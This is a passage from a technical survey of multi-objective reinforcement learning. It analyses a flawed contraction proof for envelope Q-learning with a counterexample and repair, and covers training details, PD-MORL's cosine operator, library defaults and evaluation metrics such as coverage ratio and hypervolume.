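$$\max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \max_{a'} Q'(s',a') \;\le\; Q(s',a^*) - Q'(s',a^*),$$

and the right-hand side cannot exceed the largest gap between the two functions. Discounting supplies the factor $\gamma$. *Networked Restless Multi-Arm Bandits with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the argument depends on using the same action in both functions, which is why it breaks down for that paper's own algorithm, where the maximisation is only approximate.

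Yang and colleagues do use the same choice in both functions. Their filter picks an action $a'$ and a preference $\omega'$, and they arrive correctly at the bound

$$\gamma\,\big|\omega^\top\big(Q(s',a',\omega')-Q'(s',a',\omega')\big)\big|.$$

The last line of the proof then replaces this expression with $\gamma\,d(Q,Q')$. But the expression weights the vectors stored under $\omega'$ with $\omega$, while $d$ weights them with $\omega'$, so the definition of $d$ does not bound the expression.

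A very small environment shows that the theorem itself fails, and not only its proof. There is one state and one action, the reward is always (0, 0), and $\gamma = 0.9$. Write a preference as $\omega = (w, 1-w)$, and let

$$Q(\omega) = (0,0), \qquad Q'(\omega) = 10\,(1-w,\,-w).$$

Under its own preference, each vector of the second function has utility

$$\omega^\top Q'(\omega) = 10\,w(1-w) - 10\,(1-w)w = 0.$$

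The first function also has utility 0 everywhere, so $d(Q,Q') = 0$. Now apply the envelope filter to $Q'$. The vector stored under another preference $\omega' = (w', 1-w')$ has, for $\omega$, the utility

$$\omega^\top Q'(\omega') = 10\,w(1-w') - 10\,(1-w)w' = 10\,(w-w').$$

This is highest at $w' = 0$, so the filter returns the vector stored under (0, 1), which is (10, 0). The updated functions are

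$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(\omega) = (0,0), \qquad (\mathcal{T}Q')(\omega) = 0.9\,(10,0) = (9,0),$$

and their distance is

$$d(\mathcal{T}Q,\mathcal{T}Q') = \max_{0\le w\le 1} 9w = 9.$$

A contraction would have kept the distance at 0. Replacing $\gamma$ with a larger constant would not help, because any constant times 0 is 0, not 9.

All rewards are zero, so the correct utilities are also zero. The utilities under $Q'$ were all correct until the envelope update made them wrong. Further sweeps remove this error. The scalarised update would not introduce it, because multiplying each vector by 0.9 leaves the utilities at zero.

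| Sweeps from $Q'$ | Vector under (1, 0), envelope | Largest utility error, envelope | Largest utility error, scalarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −10) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (9, 0) | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | (8.1, 0) | 8.1 | 0 |
| 10 | (3.49, 0) | 3.49 | 0 |
| 44 | (0.10, 0) | 0.10 | 0 |

One reviewer came close to finding the error. The paper by Yang and colleagues appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, and its published reviews show that this reviewer could not verify the first two theorems. The reviewer asked, among other things, how two lines near the end of the contraction proof were connected, which is apparently the step that fails. The reviewer suspected skipped steps rather than a mistake, and raised the score after the authors responded. A second reviewer followed the proofs with some effort. The published version justifies the step by noting that a supremum over all actions is at least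 as large as the value at one action. That is true, but it doesn't address the problem, which is with the preference rather than the action.

### Why repeated updates converge anyway

In the table, the error jumps once and then shrinks by a factor of exactly 0.9. The same happens in general, because applying the operator once makes any function matched.

To see this, take any $Q$ and compare the updated entries for two preferences $\omega$ and $\omega'$. (Assume, as the definition of the filter does, that some stored vector attains the maximum.) The entry under $\omega'$ has, for $\omega$, the utility

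$$\omega^\top(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a,\omega') = \omega^\top r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\omega^\top(\mathcal{H}Q)(s',\omega')\big].$$

The vector $(\mathcal{H}Q)(s',\omega')$ is one of those stored for $s'$. Its utility for $\omega$ therefore cannot exceed the highest that any stored vector offers, which is what the filter finds when it searches for $\omega$ itself:

$$\omega^\top(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a,\omega') \;\le\; \omega^\top r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a',\omega''}\omega^\top Q(s',a',\omega'')\Big] = \omega^\top(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a,\omega).$$

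So no updated entry stored under another preference is better for $\omega$ than its own.

On matched functions the usual contraction argument works. If $Q$ is matched, the search over other preferences cannot raise the maximum, and

$$\omega^\top(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a,\omega) = \omega^\top r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}\omega^\top Q(s',a',\omega)\Big].$$

For two matched functions, subtract one such equation from the other. The rewards cancel, and the difference between the two maxima is at most the largest difference at a single action. This time $\omega$ both selects the entries and weights them, so $d$ does limit the gap:

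$$\big|\omega^\top(\mathcal{T}Q-\mathcal{T}Q')(s,a,\omega)\big| \le \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}\big|\omega^\top(Q-Q')(s',a',\omega)\big|\Big] \le \gamma\,d(Q,Q').$$

The optimal function $Q^*$ is matched, and from the first sweep onwards so is $\mathcal{T}^nQ$. Comparing the two gives, for every $n \ge 1$,

$$d(\mathcal{T}^nQ,Q^*) \le \gamma^{\,n-1}\,d(\mathcal{T}Q,Q^*).$$

The right-hand side goes to zero, which gives the third theorem. The drawback of the repair is that the bound starts from the error after the first sweep, which in the counterexample is 9 even though the initial error was 0.

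Later papers that rely on the contraction mostly need only this weaker version. Zhou, Chen and Gu (2020), in *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models*, state that the contraction holds for any two functions, which is false. Their error bound of $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$ after $t$ updates still holds, because their algorithm starts from the constant $1/(1-\gamma)$ on every objective, and their proof compares only the functions produced from that start with an optimal one. A constant function is matched because it stores the same vector under every preference. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the envelope update to rewards learned from pairwise comparisons of behaviour. They also cite the contraction as proven, but they use only the convergence.

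The convergence proof for PD-MORL has a different error. Its operator never searches other preferences, so the faulty step does not arise. The operator multiplies each action's utility by the cosine of the angle between the preference and the stored vector, then picks the action with the highest product. The contraction proof of Basaklar and colleagues assumes that this action also has the highest utility, which need not be true. Suppose there is one state, two actions, no reward, and the preference (1, 0). Two functions both store (1, 0) for the first action. They differ only in the vector for the second action, which is (2, 3) in the first function and (2, 4) in the second. The distance between the functions is 0, since objective 2 has no weight. The product for the first action is 1 in both, while the product for the second action is 1.11 with (2, 3) and 0.89 with (2, 4). The operator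 therefore picks a utility of 2 from the first function and 1 from the second, and after discounting the results are 0.9 apart. Matching can't repair this, because the operator may pick an action of lower utility even when all the stored values are optimal.

### Where utilities settle and vectors may not

Convergence in $d$ means that utilities converge, but not necessarily the value vectors. Suppose one function stores (9.01, 2) for one action and (2, 9) for another, under every preference, while a second function stores (9, 2) and (2, 9.01). Corresponding entries differ by at most 0.01. At equal weights, though, the vector with the highest utility is (9.01, 2) in the first function and (2, 9.01) in the second. After discounting by 0.9, the two targets have the same utility but differ by 6.3 on each objective.

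A stricter distance that compares whole vectors would therefore not fix the second theorem. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) proves a similar negative result for agents that track both a reward and a cost and must keep the cost within a budget. In its example, two functions that differ by an arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$ differ by at least 1 after one update, because the small difference in predicted cost decides whether an action fits the budget.

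When vectors tie exactly, they may never converge. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an example for agents that learn the return's whole probability distribution, not just its average. In it, two actions have the same average return but different distributions. If the tie-breaking rule depends on the current estimate, the updates can alternate between the two distributions forever, even if the first estimate is optimal. An envelope filter with such a rule could also alternate between (9, 2) and (2, 9) when the weights are equal, and Zhou and colleagues explicitly allow any choice among tied vectors.

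Yang and colleagues consider all the possible limits as good as $Q^*$, since they differ from it only at ties. This is right for a user whose preference is exactly the one that produces the tie. It is less satisfactory for someone who reads the stored vector as a forecast, because they may expect 9 on speed and 2 on safety and get the reverse. The claim also doesn't extend to every function at distance zero from $Q^*$, since the function $Q'$ in the counterexample is one of these and its vectors don't describe any policy.

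Repeated exact updates do remove such impossible vectors. After $n$ sweeps, each stored vector is the expected discounted reward of some plan that an agent could follow for $n$ steps, plus $\gamma^n$ times an average of vectors from the initial function. The second term goes to zero, so with finitely many states and actions the stored vectors approach attainable returns. If only one attainable return has the highest utility for $\omega$, the vector under $\omega$ must converge to it. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) makes the corresponding inference for a different algorithm, and also requires the optimal vector to be unique.

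### Equal utilities at every sweep

The repair has a consequence that Yang and colleagues do not draw. Let the scalarised and the envelope update start from the same matched function, for instance a table of zeros, and let both perform exact sweeps. Write $U_n(s,a,\omega)$ for the utility, under $\omega$, of the entry stored under $\omega$ after $n$ sweeps. For the scalarised update,

$$U_{n+1}(s,a,\omega) = \omega^\top r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} U_n(s',a',\omega)\Big].$$

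The envelope update follows the same equation because its function is matched at the start and stays matched. Since the starting point is also the same, the utilities are equal after every sweep, and the envelope update's larger search does not make it converge faster.

The envelope and scalarised updates can differ from an unmatched start, and the envelope utilities are then at least as high at every sweep. Whether that helps depends on the initial function. If some policy can achieve each initial vector as its return, neither method can rise above the optimal utilities, so the envelope update is never further from them than the scalarised one. This was the case for the network with two swapped entries. In the counterexample, no policy could achieve the initial vectors, and the envelope update was worse at every sweep. There is no particular reason to expect an untrained network to contain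 attainable returns.

Yang and colleagues write that envelope updates "can have better sample efficiency in theory", and later present an experiment as support for their theoretical analysis. A third NeurIPS reviewer of the paper found no theory behind the efficiency claim, and pointed out that training each recorded transition under more preferences does not change how often the agent interacts with the environment. The reviewer was right about the theory, because none of the three theorems compares the two updates or counts samples. With exact sweeps from a matched start, neither update has an advantage. Any advantage must come from updating only some entries at a time or from the network's approximation errors. The example of the swapped entries makes such an advantage plausible but does not measure it.

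The amount of data that Zhou and colleagues' method needs does not depend on the number of preferences, and they suggest that the envelope operator can thus make learning more sample-efficient. They compare it with an agent that collects fresh data for each preference. Scalarised updates on the same batch of data, starting from the same constant values, would produce the same utilities as envelope updates. The saving comes from reusing the data, which multi-objective fitted Q-iteration already did.

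The later method *Q-Pensieve* (Hung, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends the envelope idea without closing this gap. It keeps snapshots of earlier value functions and searches across both preferences and snapshots when improving a policy. When evaluating a policy, it uses only the entries for that policy's own preference. The paper proves that the policies converge to an optimal one for every preference, but the theorem gives no convergence rate. The case for better sample efficiency is based on experiments.

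### Updating a few entries at a time

Real training updates only a small batch of entries at a time instead of performing a full sweep, so the function may not stay matched. Yang and colleagues address this with another theorem, adapted from work on dynamic programming. The theorem requires a shrinking sequence of sets of value functions, where one full update moves any function in one set into the next. Each set must also impose its conditions on every entry separately, because otherwise updating one entry could break a condition that involves another.

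Sets built from $d$ alone do not qualify, since the counterexample leaves even the set at distance zero. Adding the requirement that functions be matched does not help, because matching compares entries with one another. A different condition works. Let $U^*(s,a,\omega)$ be the highest utility that any policy can achieve for $\omega$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be a margin of error. Require of each stored vector $q = Q(s,a,\omega)$ that

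$$\omega'^\top q \le U^*(s,a,\omega') + c \;\text{ for every } \omega', \qquad \omega^\top q \ge U^*(s,a,\omega) - c.$$

The vector must not greatly overestimate the value under any preference, or greatly underestimate it under its own preference. Any bounded function meets both conditions if $c$ is large enough.

If all entries satisfy the conditions with margin $c$, updating one entry reduces its margin to $\gamma c$. Under any weighting, the utility of any vector the filter selects in the next states is at most $c above the best attainable, so after discounting, the new entry's utility is at most $\gamma c$ above it. The filter's candidates also include the entries for $\omega$ itself, so the selected vector's utility for $\omega$ is at most $c$ below the best, and the new entry's is at most $\gamma c$ below. Once every entry has been updated, the conditions hold everywhere with margin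 $\gamma c$, and each further round of updates shrinks the margin by the factor $\gamma$ again.

Convergence therefore holds even with partial updates, in any order, as long as there are finitely many entries and each one keeps being updated. The argument does not show which of the two updates converges faster.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Neural networks do not carry out even these partial updates exactly. Yang and colleagues argue, for ordinary Q-values, that if the network always ends up within $\epsilon$ of the exact update, the final error is at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For the envelope update, this argument holds only if $\epsilon$ bounds the error of each vector under every preference, and bounding the error in $d$ is not enough.

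The one-state environment shows why. Start from zeros, and suppose that after each exact update the network adds $10\,(1-w,-w)$ to the vector stored under $\omega = (w,1-w)$. This leaves every utility unchanged, so the fitting error measured by $d$ is 0 and the bound on the final error is also 0. But if one exact update produces the vector $(x,0)$ for all preferences, the network changes the vector stored under (0, 1) to $(x+10,0)$, and the next exact update uses that vector to produce $(0.9(x+10),0)$ for all preferences. The first component goes 0, 9, 17.1 and so on towards 90, even though the environment has no rewards. The case is contrived, but it is a reason for caution about the loss that Yang and colleagues use towards the end of training, which compares only utilities. Nobody knows in advance what $\epsilon$ a given network will achieve under either measure.

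The filter searches only a finite sample of preferences. The convergence argument still holds as long as the sample includes $\omega$ itself, as it does in Yang and colleagues' algorithm, because the proof for partial updates uses only $\omega$ to establish the lower limit. Yang and colleagues also assume that training can update the entries for each $\omega$ infinitely often. If training draws preferences from a continuous distribution, however, the probability of ever drawing a given one is zero. For almost every preference a user might have, the agent therefore depends on the network to generalise from nearby preferences.

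Interpolating between preferences is reasonable for the optimal utilities because they change gradually with the weights. Zhou and colleagues show that, with $m$ objectives and rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal utility changes by at most $m/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in any weight. With two objectives and $\gamma = 0.9$, shifting each weight by 0.01 changes the optimal utility by at most 0.2, out of a possible 10. However, the network has to output vectors, and the optimal vectors are harder to interpolate because they can jump wherever the best policy changes.

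Finally, the proofs assume that the agent gets the experience it needs. The operator averages over all next states using their true probabilities, while a learning agent sees one next state at a time. Every state and action must also keep being updated. During training, Yang and colleagues' agent mostly takes the action that currently looks best for a sampled preference, and occasionally a random one. In a large environment, this does not guarantee that it will reach the states where a good compromise becomes possible. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a simulator that can produce next states for any state and action on request. An agent talking to callers or controlling a robot does not have such a simulator.

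## Training the network

The convergence argument relies on updating each stored entry exactly. A neural network has no separate entries to update, so Yang and colleagues train theirs by gradient descent on small batches of recorded transitions.

### Gathering experience and forming targets

Before each episode, the agent draws a preference $\omega$ at random and keeps it until the episode ends. At each step it takes the action with the highest utility $\omega^\top Q(s,a,\omega)$, or, with probability $\varepsilon$, a random action. In the dialogue experiments $\varepsilon$ starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero. The agent stores each transition $(s,a,r,s')$ in a replay buffer without $\omega$.

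For a learning step, the agent draws $N_\tau$ transitions from the buffer and a set $W$ of $N_\omega$ new preferences, and pairs every transition with every preference. The target for transition $j$ and preference $\omega_i$ is

$$y_{ij} = r_j + \gamma\,\arg_Q\max_{a',\,\omega'\in W}\;\omega_i^\top Q(s'_j,a',\omega'),$$

or just $r_j$ if the episode ended there. A gradient step then moves the network's output for each pair towards its target.

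The maximum covers only the preferences in $W$. If $N_\omega = 1$, $W$ contains only $\omega_i$, and the envelope update is identical to the scalarised one. With more preferences, the search is more likely to find a better vector if the network has one. Suppose the network outputs such a vector for 5% of all preferences. With 32 uniformly drawn preferences, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 31 other than $\omega_i$ falls in that 5%, compared with 14% when $W$ has only four preferences.

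The distribution of the preferences also matters. Yang and colleagues draw positive Gaussian numbers and rescale them to sum to one, and they call the resulting distribution nearly uniform. If the Gaussians are centred on zero and have equal spread, equal weights are twice as likely as either extreme when there are two objectives. With six objectives, even a uniform distribution gives some objective a weight above 0.9 in only 6 of 100,000 draws. An agent that trains for 5,000 episodes would probably never play an episode with such a preference, although a few would appear in its learning steps. Demirel, Soldati and Wang (2026) apply envelope Q-learning to mobile networks in *From Intents to Actions*. To spread the preferences more evenly, they divide the preference space into regions of equal volume, assign the regions to parallel copies of the agent, and sample uniformly within each region.

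### Why old transitions can serve new preferences

As in multi-objective fitted Q-iteration, a recorded transition is valid for any preference because preferences don't affect the environment. If the dialogue assistant asked a question while serving a hurried caller, the recorded reward of −1 on brevity lowers utility by 0.8 for a caller with a brevity weight of 0.8, and by 0.2 for one with a weight of 0.2. What the assistant did next doesn't matter, because the target takes a separate maximum over next actions for each preference.

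Yang and colleagues adapted this reuse from hindsight experience replay, which replays past experience as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal. In PD-MORL, Basaklar and colleagues use relabelling to balance the training data across preferences. When a walking robot prioritizes saving energy, it moves slowly and falls less often, so these episodes last longer and fill more of the buffer than episodes in which it prioritizes speed. Relabelling gives the speed preference as many training pairs as any other, but most of those pairs still come from slow walking, and relabelling can't add data on fast strides that the robot never tried.

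The two methods also relabel transitions at different times. Yang and colleagues draw new preferences each time they replay a transition. Basaklar and colleagues store each transition once with its original preference and $N_\omega$ more times with random preferences, so a buffer of a given size holds fewer distinct transitions.

### The network and the cost of the search

Fruit tree navigation is one of Yang and colleagues' test tasks. The agent goes left or right at each of six forks in a binary tree, then collects a fruit with six nutrient values, one per objective. The network's 8 inputs are two coordinates for the state, which is the agent's position in the tree, and six preference weights. The network has four hidden layers of 128, 256, 512 and 256 units, and 12 outputs, one for each combination of action and objective. It has about 300,000 parameters, while the tree's 64 fruits have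 384 nutrient values in total.

A batch of 32 transitions and 32 preferences gives 1,024 pairs. For each pair, the envelope search compares 64 vectors, one for each combination of two actions and 32 preferences. This makes 65,536 comparisons per learning step, while the scalarised update makes 2,048.

The extra comparisons nevertheless add little computation. Both updates need the network's output for the same 1,024 combinations of next state and preference, and the envelope search reuses each output for all 32 values of $\omega_i$. Running the network once takes about 300,000 multiplications, while computing one utility takes six, so the search takes about as much computation as 1.3 runs of the network. The number of comparisons grows with the square of $N_\omega$, but at 128 preferences it is still only about a million, while the network has to run 4,096 times on the next states alone.

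Yang and colleagues' scalarised baseline outputs one number per action instead of a vector. It therefore differs from the envelope agent in both its output format and its update, and either difference could explain a better score for the envelope agent.

### A delayed copy and a choice of transitions

Yang and colleagues compute the targets with a second network, the target network, because the targets would shift with every learning step if the network being trained computed them. The target network is a copy of the first that they refresh every 100 steps. They combine it with double Q-learning, in which the current network chooses the best candidate and the target network estimates that candidate's value. An error then inflates the target only if it is present in both networks.

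In the earlier fork example, the network stored (8, 9) instead of the correct (2, 9) under $\omega_2$, and the envelope update for $\omega_1 = (0.8, 0.2)$ selected that impossible vector. Suppose the copy still holds (2, 9). The current network makes the same bad choice, but the target becomes $0.9 \times (2, 9) = (1.8, 8.1)$, with a utility of 3.06 instead of the inflated 7.38. This is below the correct utility of 6.84, but an underestimate is safer than an overestimate because later maximisations tend not to select it. The copy gives only partial protection, because it was identical to the current network at most 100 steps earlier and shares many of its errors.

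The agent also doesn't draw transitions from the buffer evenly. With prioritised replay, a transition's chance of selection is proportional to

$$p = \big|\omega^\top y - \omega^\top Q(s,a,\omega)\big|,$$

where $\omega$ is a randomly drawn preference. A transition whose predicted utility is off by 4 is thus four times as likely to be replayed as one that is off by 1. The weakness is that a single preference decides the priority, while the learning step then uses the transition for 32 of them. A transition may look well learned under one preference and be badly wrong under another. Demirel and colleagues refresh the priorities using relabelled preferences.

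In the fruit tree experiments, the buffer holds 4,000 transitions. Each episode lasts six steps, so the buffer covers roughly the most recent 670 of the 5,000 training episodes.

### Two losses

A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. Yang and colleagues use two:

$$L^A = \mathbb{E}\big[\|y - Q(s,a,\omega)\|_2^2\big], \qquad L^B = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\omega^\top y - \omega^\top Q(s,a,\omega)|\,\big].$$

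$L^A$ is the squared error over all objectives, while $L^B$ is the absolute error in utility. Training minimises $(1-\lambda)L^A + \lambda L^B$, with $\lambda$ increasing from 0 to 1 as training proceeds. The increase is exponential in the dialogue experiments.

Suppose the target for $\omega = (0.8, 0.2)$ is (9, 2) and the network predicts (6, 6). Then $L^A$ is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. Its gradient pushes the first number up and the second down, straight towards the target. The target's utility is 7.6 and the prediction's is 6, so $L^B$ is 1.6. Its gradient pushes the prediction in the direction of $\omega$, which raises both numbers even though the second is already too high.

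Yang and colleagues argue that $L^A$ has many local minima in which training can get stuck, because the best returns form a large number of separate points. $L^B$ has fewer local minima, but it is too flat, because many different vectors have the right utility. They therefore combine the two losses using homotopy optimisation, which changes the problem gradually and starts each stage from the solution to the previous one. $L^A$ first brings the predictions near real returns, and $L^B$ then moves them towards better utility.

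A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Yang and colleagues asked for intuition about why $L^B$ should be smoother. A likely reason is that the best utility changes gradually with the preference while the best vector can jump, so a network with smooth outputs can fit the utility more easily.

Another reviewer asked why the shift runs towards $L^B$, since $L^A$ is the standard loss for this kind of network and one would expect training to finish with it. Homotopy methods normally start with an easy problem and end with the one that matters, which also suggests ending with $L^A$, because Yang and colleagues say it has more local minima. The chosen order makes sense if only utility matters in the end. The agent picks its actions by utility alone, and the distance $d$ in the convergence proofs compares only utilities. But the envelope update needs accurate vectors throughout training.

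The value of $\lambda$ is also a poor guide to which loss has more influence. In the example above, the gradient of $L^A$ with respect to the prediction has length 10 and that of $L^B$ has length 0.82, so $L^A$ has more influence until $\lambda$ exceeds 0.92. If all rewards and errors were a tenth as large, $L^B$ would have more influence once $\lambda$ exceeded 0.55. The same schedule can therefore make $L^B$ the stronger influence late in training on one task and early on another.

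### What the second loss leaves free

With $m$ objectives, $L^B$ constrains one combination of the $m$ predicted numbers and leaves $m-1$ directions free (five out of six in the fruit tree task). The envelope search evaluates the same vector under all the other preferences in $W$, and the results depend on those free directions.

If training could adjust the prediction of (6, 6) without changing any other output, following the gradient of $L^B$ would move it to (7.88, 6.47), where the utility is 7.6 and the loss is zero. No policy achieves that return. Its utility under equal weights would be 7.18, while the best attainable is 5.5. An envelope update for equal weights would therefore select it and pass the error on to earlier states. Prioritised replay wouldn't prioritise correcting the faulty entry, because it uses the same utility error as $L^B$.

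The formulas suggest that this harms trained agents, but experiments have not shown it. The damage may be small, because $L^A$ should have brought most vectors close to their targets by the time $L^B$ takes over, and small utility errors then need only small corrections. But the smoothness of the network would not prevent the damage. The harmful error in the one-state counterexample is a multiple of $(1-w, -w)$, which varies so simply with $w$ that any network could produce it. A direct test would compare the predicted vectors with real returns, objective by objective, at the end of training. Comparing agents trained to $\lambda = 1$ with agents whose $\lambda$ stops earlier would also help.

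### An actor-critic for Super Mario

For the video game Super Mario Bros., Yang and colleagues use an actor-critic method, which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to evaluate them. The actor outputs a probability for each of seven actions, such as running right or jumping. The critic outputs $V(s,\omega)$, a predicted return on each of five objectives: progress, time, survival, coins and defeated enemies. The actor and critic share three image-processing layers that take in the last four frames of the game, and the preference enters the network after those layers. Sixteen workers play in parallel under different preferences, and training takes about ten hours.

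The critic's target $y$ for preference $\omega$ is the reward plus the discounted vector $V(s',\omega')$, where $\omega'$ is the sampled preference whose vector has the highest utility for $\omega$. The published formula also maximises over actions, but this has no effect because $V$ does not take an action as input. The actor makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, $\omega^\top(y - V(s,\omega))$, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted.

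The argument for reusing old transitions doesn't apply to this critic. Suppose that Mario can go right for a coin, which earns (1, 0), or left to defeat an enemy, which earns (0, 1), and the episode then ends. A Q-network stores a separate vector for each action, but the critic stores only one for each state and preference. If half of the replayed transitions went left, the squared error pulls $V(s,\omega)$ towards (0.5, 0.5) for every $\omega$, including that of a player who wants only coins and could get (1, 0). The envelope search can't correct this, because the critic has no better vector stored for any preference. The actor would still learn to go right for that player, because going right beats the average, but the targets for earlier states would use a utility of 0.5 instead of 1.

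Reweighting the transitions by how likely the current policy is to take the same action would correct for this, but the published pseudocode includes no such step. How much the omission mattered in the game is unknown. The convergence results for the envelope operator concern Q-values, so they do not apply to the Super Mario agent.

### The maintained implementation

Many users will encounter envelope Q-learning through MORL-Baselines, a software library of multi-objective methods. Its default settings for the algorithm differ considerably from those used in the original fruit tree experiments.

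| Setting | Yang and colleagues, fruit tree | MORL-Baselines default |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions per learning step | 32 | 256 |
| Preferences per learning step | 32 | 4 |
| Replay buffer | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Hidden layers | 128, 256, 512, 256 | 256, 256, 256, 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Refresh of the target network | every 100 steps | every 200 steps |

The original batch size is uncertain. The paper gives 32, but the sample command for the same task in its code repository, RunzheYang's *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, uses 256. With 32 preferences, a batch size of 256 would mean 8,192 pairs per learning step instead of 1,024.

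The number of preferences is the most important difference for the envelope update. With the library's four preferences, each target can use only three besides its own. If the library pairs every transition with every preference, as the paper does, both train on 1,024 pairs per step, but in the fruit tree task the library compares only 8 vectors for each pair, compared with 64 in the paper.

To explore, the repository's sample command starts by taking random actions half of the time. The library's default, after a short random start, is a constant 1%, so most of the variety in its agent's experience must come from changing the preference between episodes.

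The library may also omit the shift between the losses by default. It sets $\lambda$ to start at 0 and end at 1, but leaves the number of steps for the change unset. If this keeps $\lambda$ at 0, a user who accepts the defaults trains on $L^A$ alone, and a benchmark that runs the library unchanged would test a version with a narrow search and no second loss.

MORL-Baselines has a switch that turns off the envelope target and leaves an ordinary preference-conditioned network, so a researcher can isolate the effect of the envelope update. The method is limited to discrete actions, as listed in the library's *Overview*, because taking the maximum requires checking each action.

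### PD-MORL's cosine term

The PD-MORL operator, whose convergence proof fails, chooses the next action for the target by

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'}\; S_c\big(\omega, Q(s',a',\omega)\big)\cdot \omega^\top Q(s',a',\omega).$$

The cosine $S_c$ equals 1 when the preference and the predicted return point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the product favours returns whose proportions resemble the weights.

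Basaklar and colleagues say they multiply each action's utility by a cosine because objectives often come in very different units. In their example, energy efficiency runs from 0 to 1, a latency score runs from 1 to 10, and the user's preference is (0.9, 0.1). One action yields (0.9, 1) and the other (0.1, 10). The second has the higher utility, 1.09 against 0.91, although the user supposedly cares mostly about energy. The cosine between the preference and the action's values is 0.75 for the first action and 0.12 for the second. Multiplying utility by cosine gives 0.68 and 0.13, so the operator picks the first action.

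The example shows a real difficulty with choosing weights, but dividing the latency score by 10 is a simpler remedy. Both objectives are then on a similar scale, the utilities become 0.82 and 0.19, and the ordinary maximum also picks the first action. If the weights already account for the units, as prices do, then the second action is better and the cosine term makes the wrong choice. The term can also favor a worse action when utilities are negative, as they can be with time penalties, because the cosine is then negative too and the product is positive. For example, at equal weights, returns of (−1, −1) and (−3, −3) have utilities of −1 and −3. Both have a cosine of −1, so their products are 1 and 3, and the worse return is chosen.

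Basaklar and colleagues address a different problem with the cosine. The best return for a preference need not point in the same direction as the preference. Before the main training, they train one agent for each single objective and one for equal weights. They scale the resulting returns to unit length and interpolate between them to get an expected direction for every other preference. The cosine then compares the predicted return with that direction instead of with $\omega$. This takes $m+1$ preliminary runs for $m$ objectives, and the accuracy of the expected directions depends on the quality of those runs.

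The preliminary runs went badly for a simulated one-legged hopper. On the first objective, the run for that objective alone scored 1,778, about half the 3,533 scored by the run for the second objective alone. The run for equal weights scored lower on both objectives than the run for the second alone. Basaklar and colleagues acknowledge that these returns represent the Pareto front poorly, and suggest tuning the training settings.

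The rest of PD-MORL is more conventional. It uses the squared vector error throughout, which, unlike $L^B$, penalizes errors in every direction. Ten parallel processes each gather experience for their own share of the preferences. Robots with continuous actions have no finite list of actions to maximize over, so an actor network outputs the next action and two critics predict its vector return. The target uses whichever prediction has the lower utility for $\omega$, which makes it deliberately pessimistic, unlike the optimistic envelope update.

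## What the experiments show

An agent that must serve every preference may fail to learn the behaviour that suits some users, or it may learn that behaviour but use it for the wrong users. Some of the measures researchers have used to score envelope Q-learning detect only the first failure.

### Coverage, adaptation and hypervolume

Yang and colleagues introduced the coverage ratio for test problems with a known convex coverage set. They run the trained agent under many random preferences and collect the different returns it achieves. Precision is the share of these returns that belong to the convex coverage set. Recall is the share of the set that the agent achieved at least once. The coverage ratio is their harmonic mean:

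$$\text{CR} = \frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

It equals 1 only if the agent achieves every optimal return and no others.

The adaptation error compares utilities. Let $R_\omega$ be the agent's return when it acts for $\omega$, and $R^*_\omega$ the best attainable return for $\omega$. Then

$$\text{AE} = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\frac{|\omega^\top R_\omega-\omega^\top R^*_\omega|}{\omega^\top R^*_\omega}\right].$$

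An error of 0.01 means users lose 1% of the attainable utility on average. When the best policy is unknown, as in a video game, Yang and colleagues report average utility, the mean of $\omega^\top R_\omega$ over random preferences.

Later papers often use hypervolume, which doesn't require knowing the optimal returns either. The researcher chooses a reference point that is no better than any return of interest. Hypervolume is the volume of the region that lies above this point and below at least one of the agent's returns on every objective. In the three-action problem with reference point (0, 0), action C yields (0.6, 0.6) and covers a square of area 0.36. Actions A and B add nothing, because each yields zero on one objective. With reference point (−1, −1), the hypervolume is 3.36, and losing C would only reduce it to 3. The choice of reference point therefore affects how much a balanced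 return counts compared with an extreme one.

Neither the coverage ratio nor hypervolume depends on which preference led to which return, so an agent that gave A to users who want B, and B to users who want A, would still get full marks on both. Only its adaptation error and average utility would show the mistake. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note in *GraphAllocBench* that an agent can have a high hypervolume even if it comes close to the Pareto front only some of the time. They therefore also report the share of an agent's returns that are not dominated by its other returns.

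### Four domains and three baselines

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine on a 10 by 11 grid collects one of ten treasures. Each step subtracts 1 from the time objective, and treasures further from the start are worth more. Other researchers built this problem to show which optimal solutions weighted sums miss. Yang and colleagues adjusted it so that all ten optimal returns belong to the convex coverage set, and trained each agent for 2,000 episodes.

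Each fruit in the fruit tree has six random nutrient values, which Yang and colleagues scale so that every fruit's vector has the same length. Among vectors of equal length, the one pointing in the direction of $\omega$ has the highest utility, so each fruit is the best choice for the preference proportional to it. Trees of depth 5, 6 and 7 therefore have 32, 64 and 128 optimal returns. Training lasts 5,000 episodes, enough to visit each fruit about 78 times at depth 6 and 39 times at depth 7 if the agent spreads its visits evenly, so the task mainly tests whether one network can store many returns and pick the right one, and tests exploration only lightly.

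The third domain is the restaurant dialogue system. The fourth is the first stage of Super Mario Bros., with 32,000 training episodes and 500 test episodes under random preferences.

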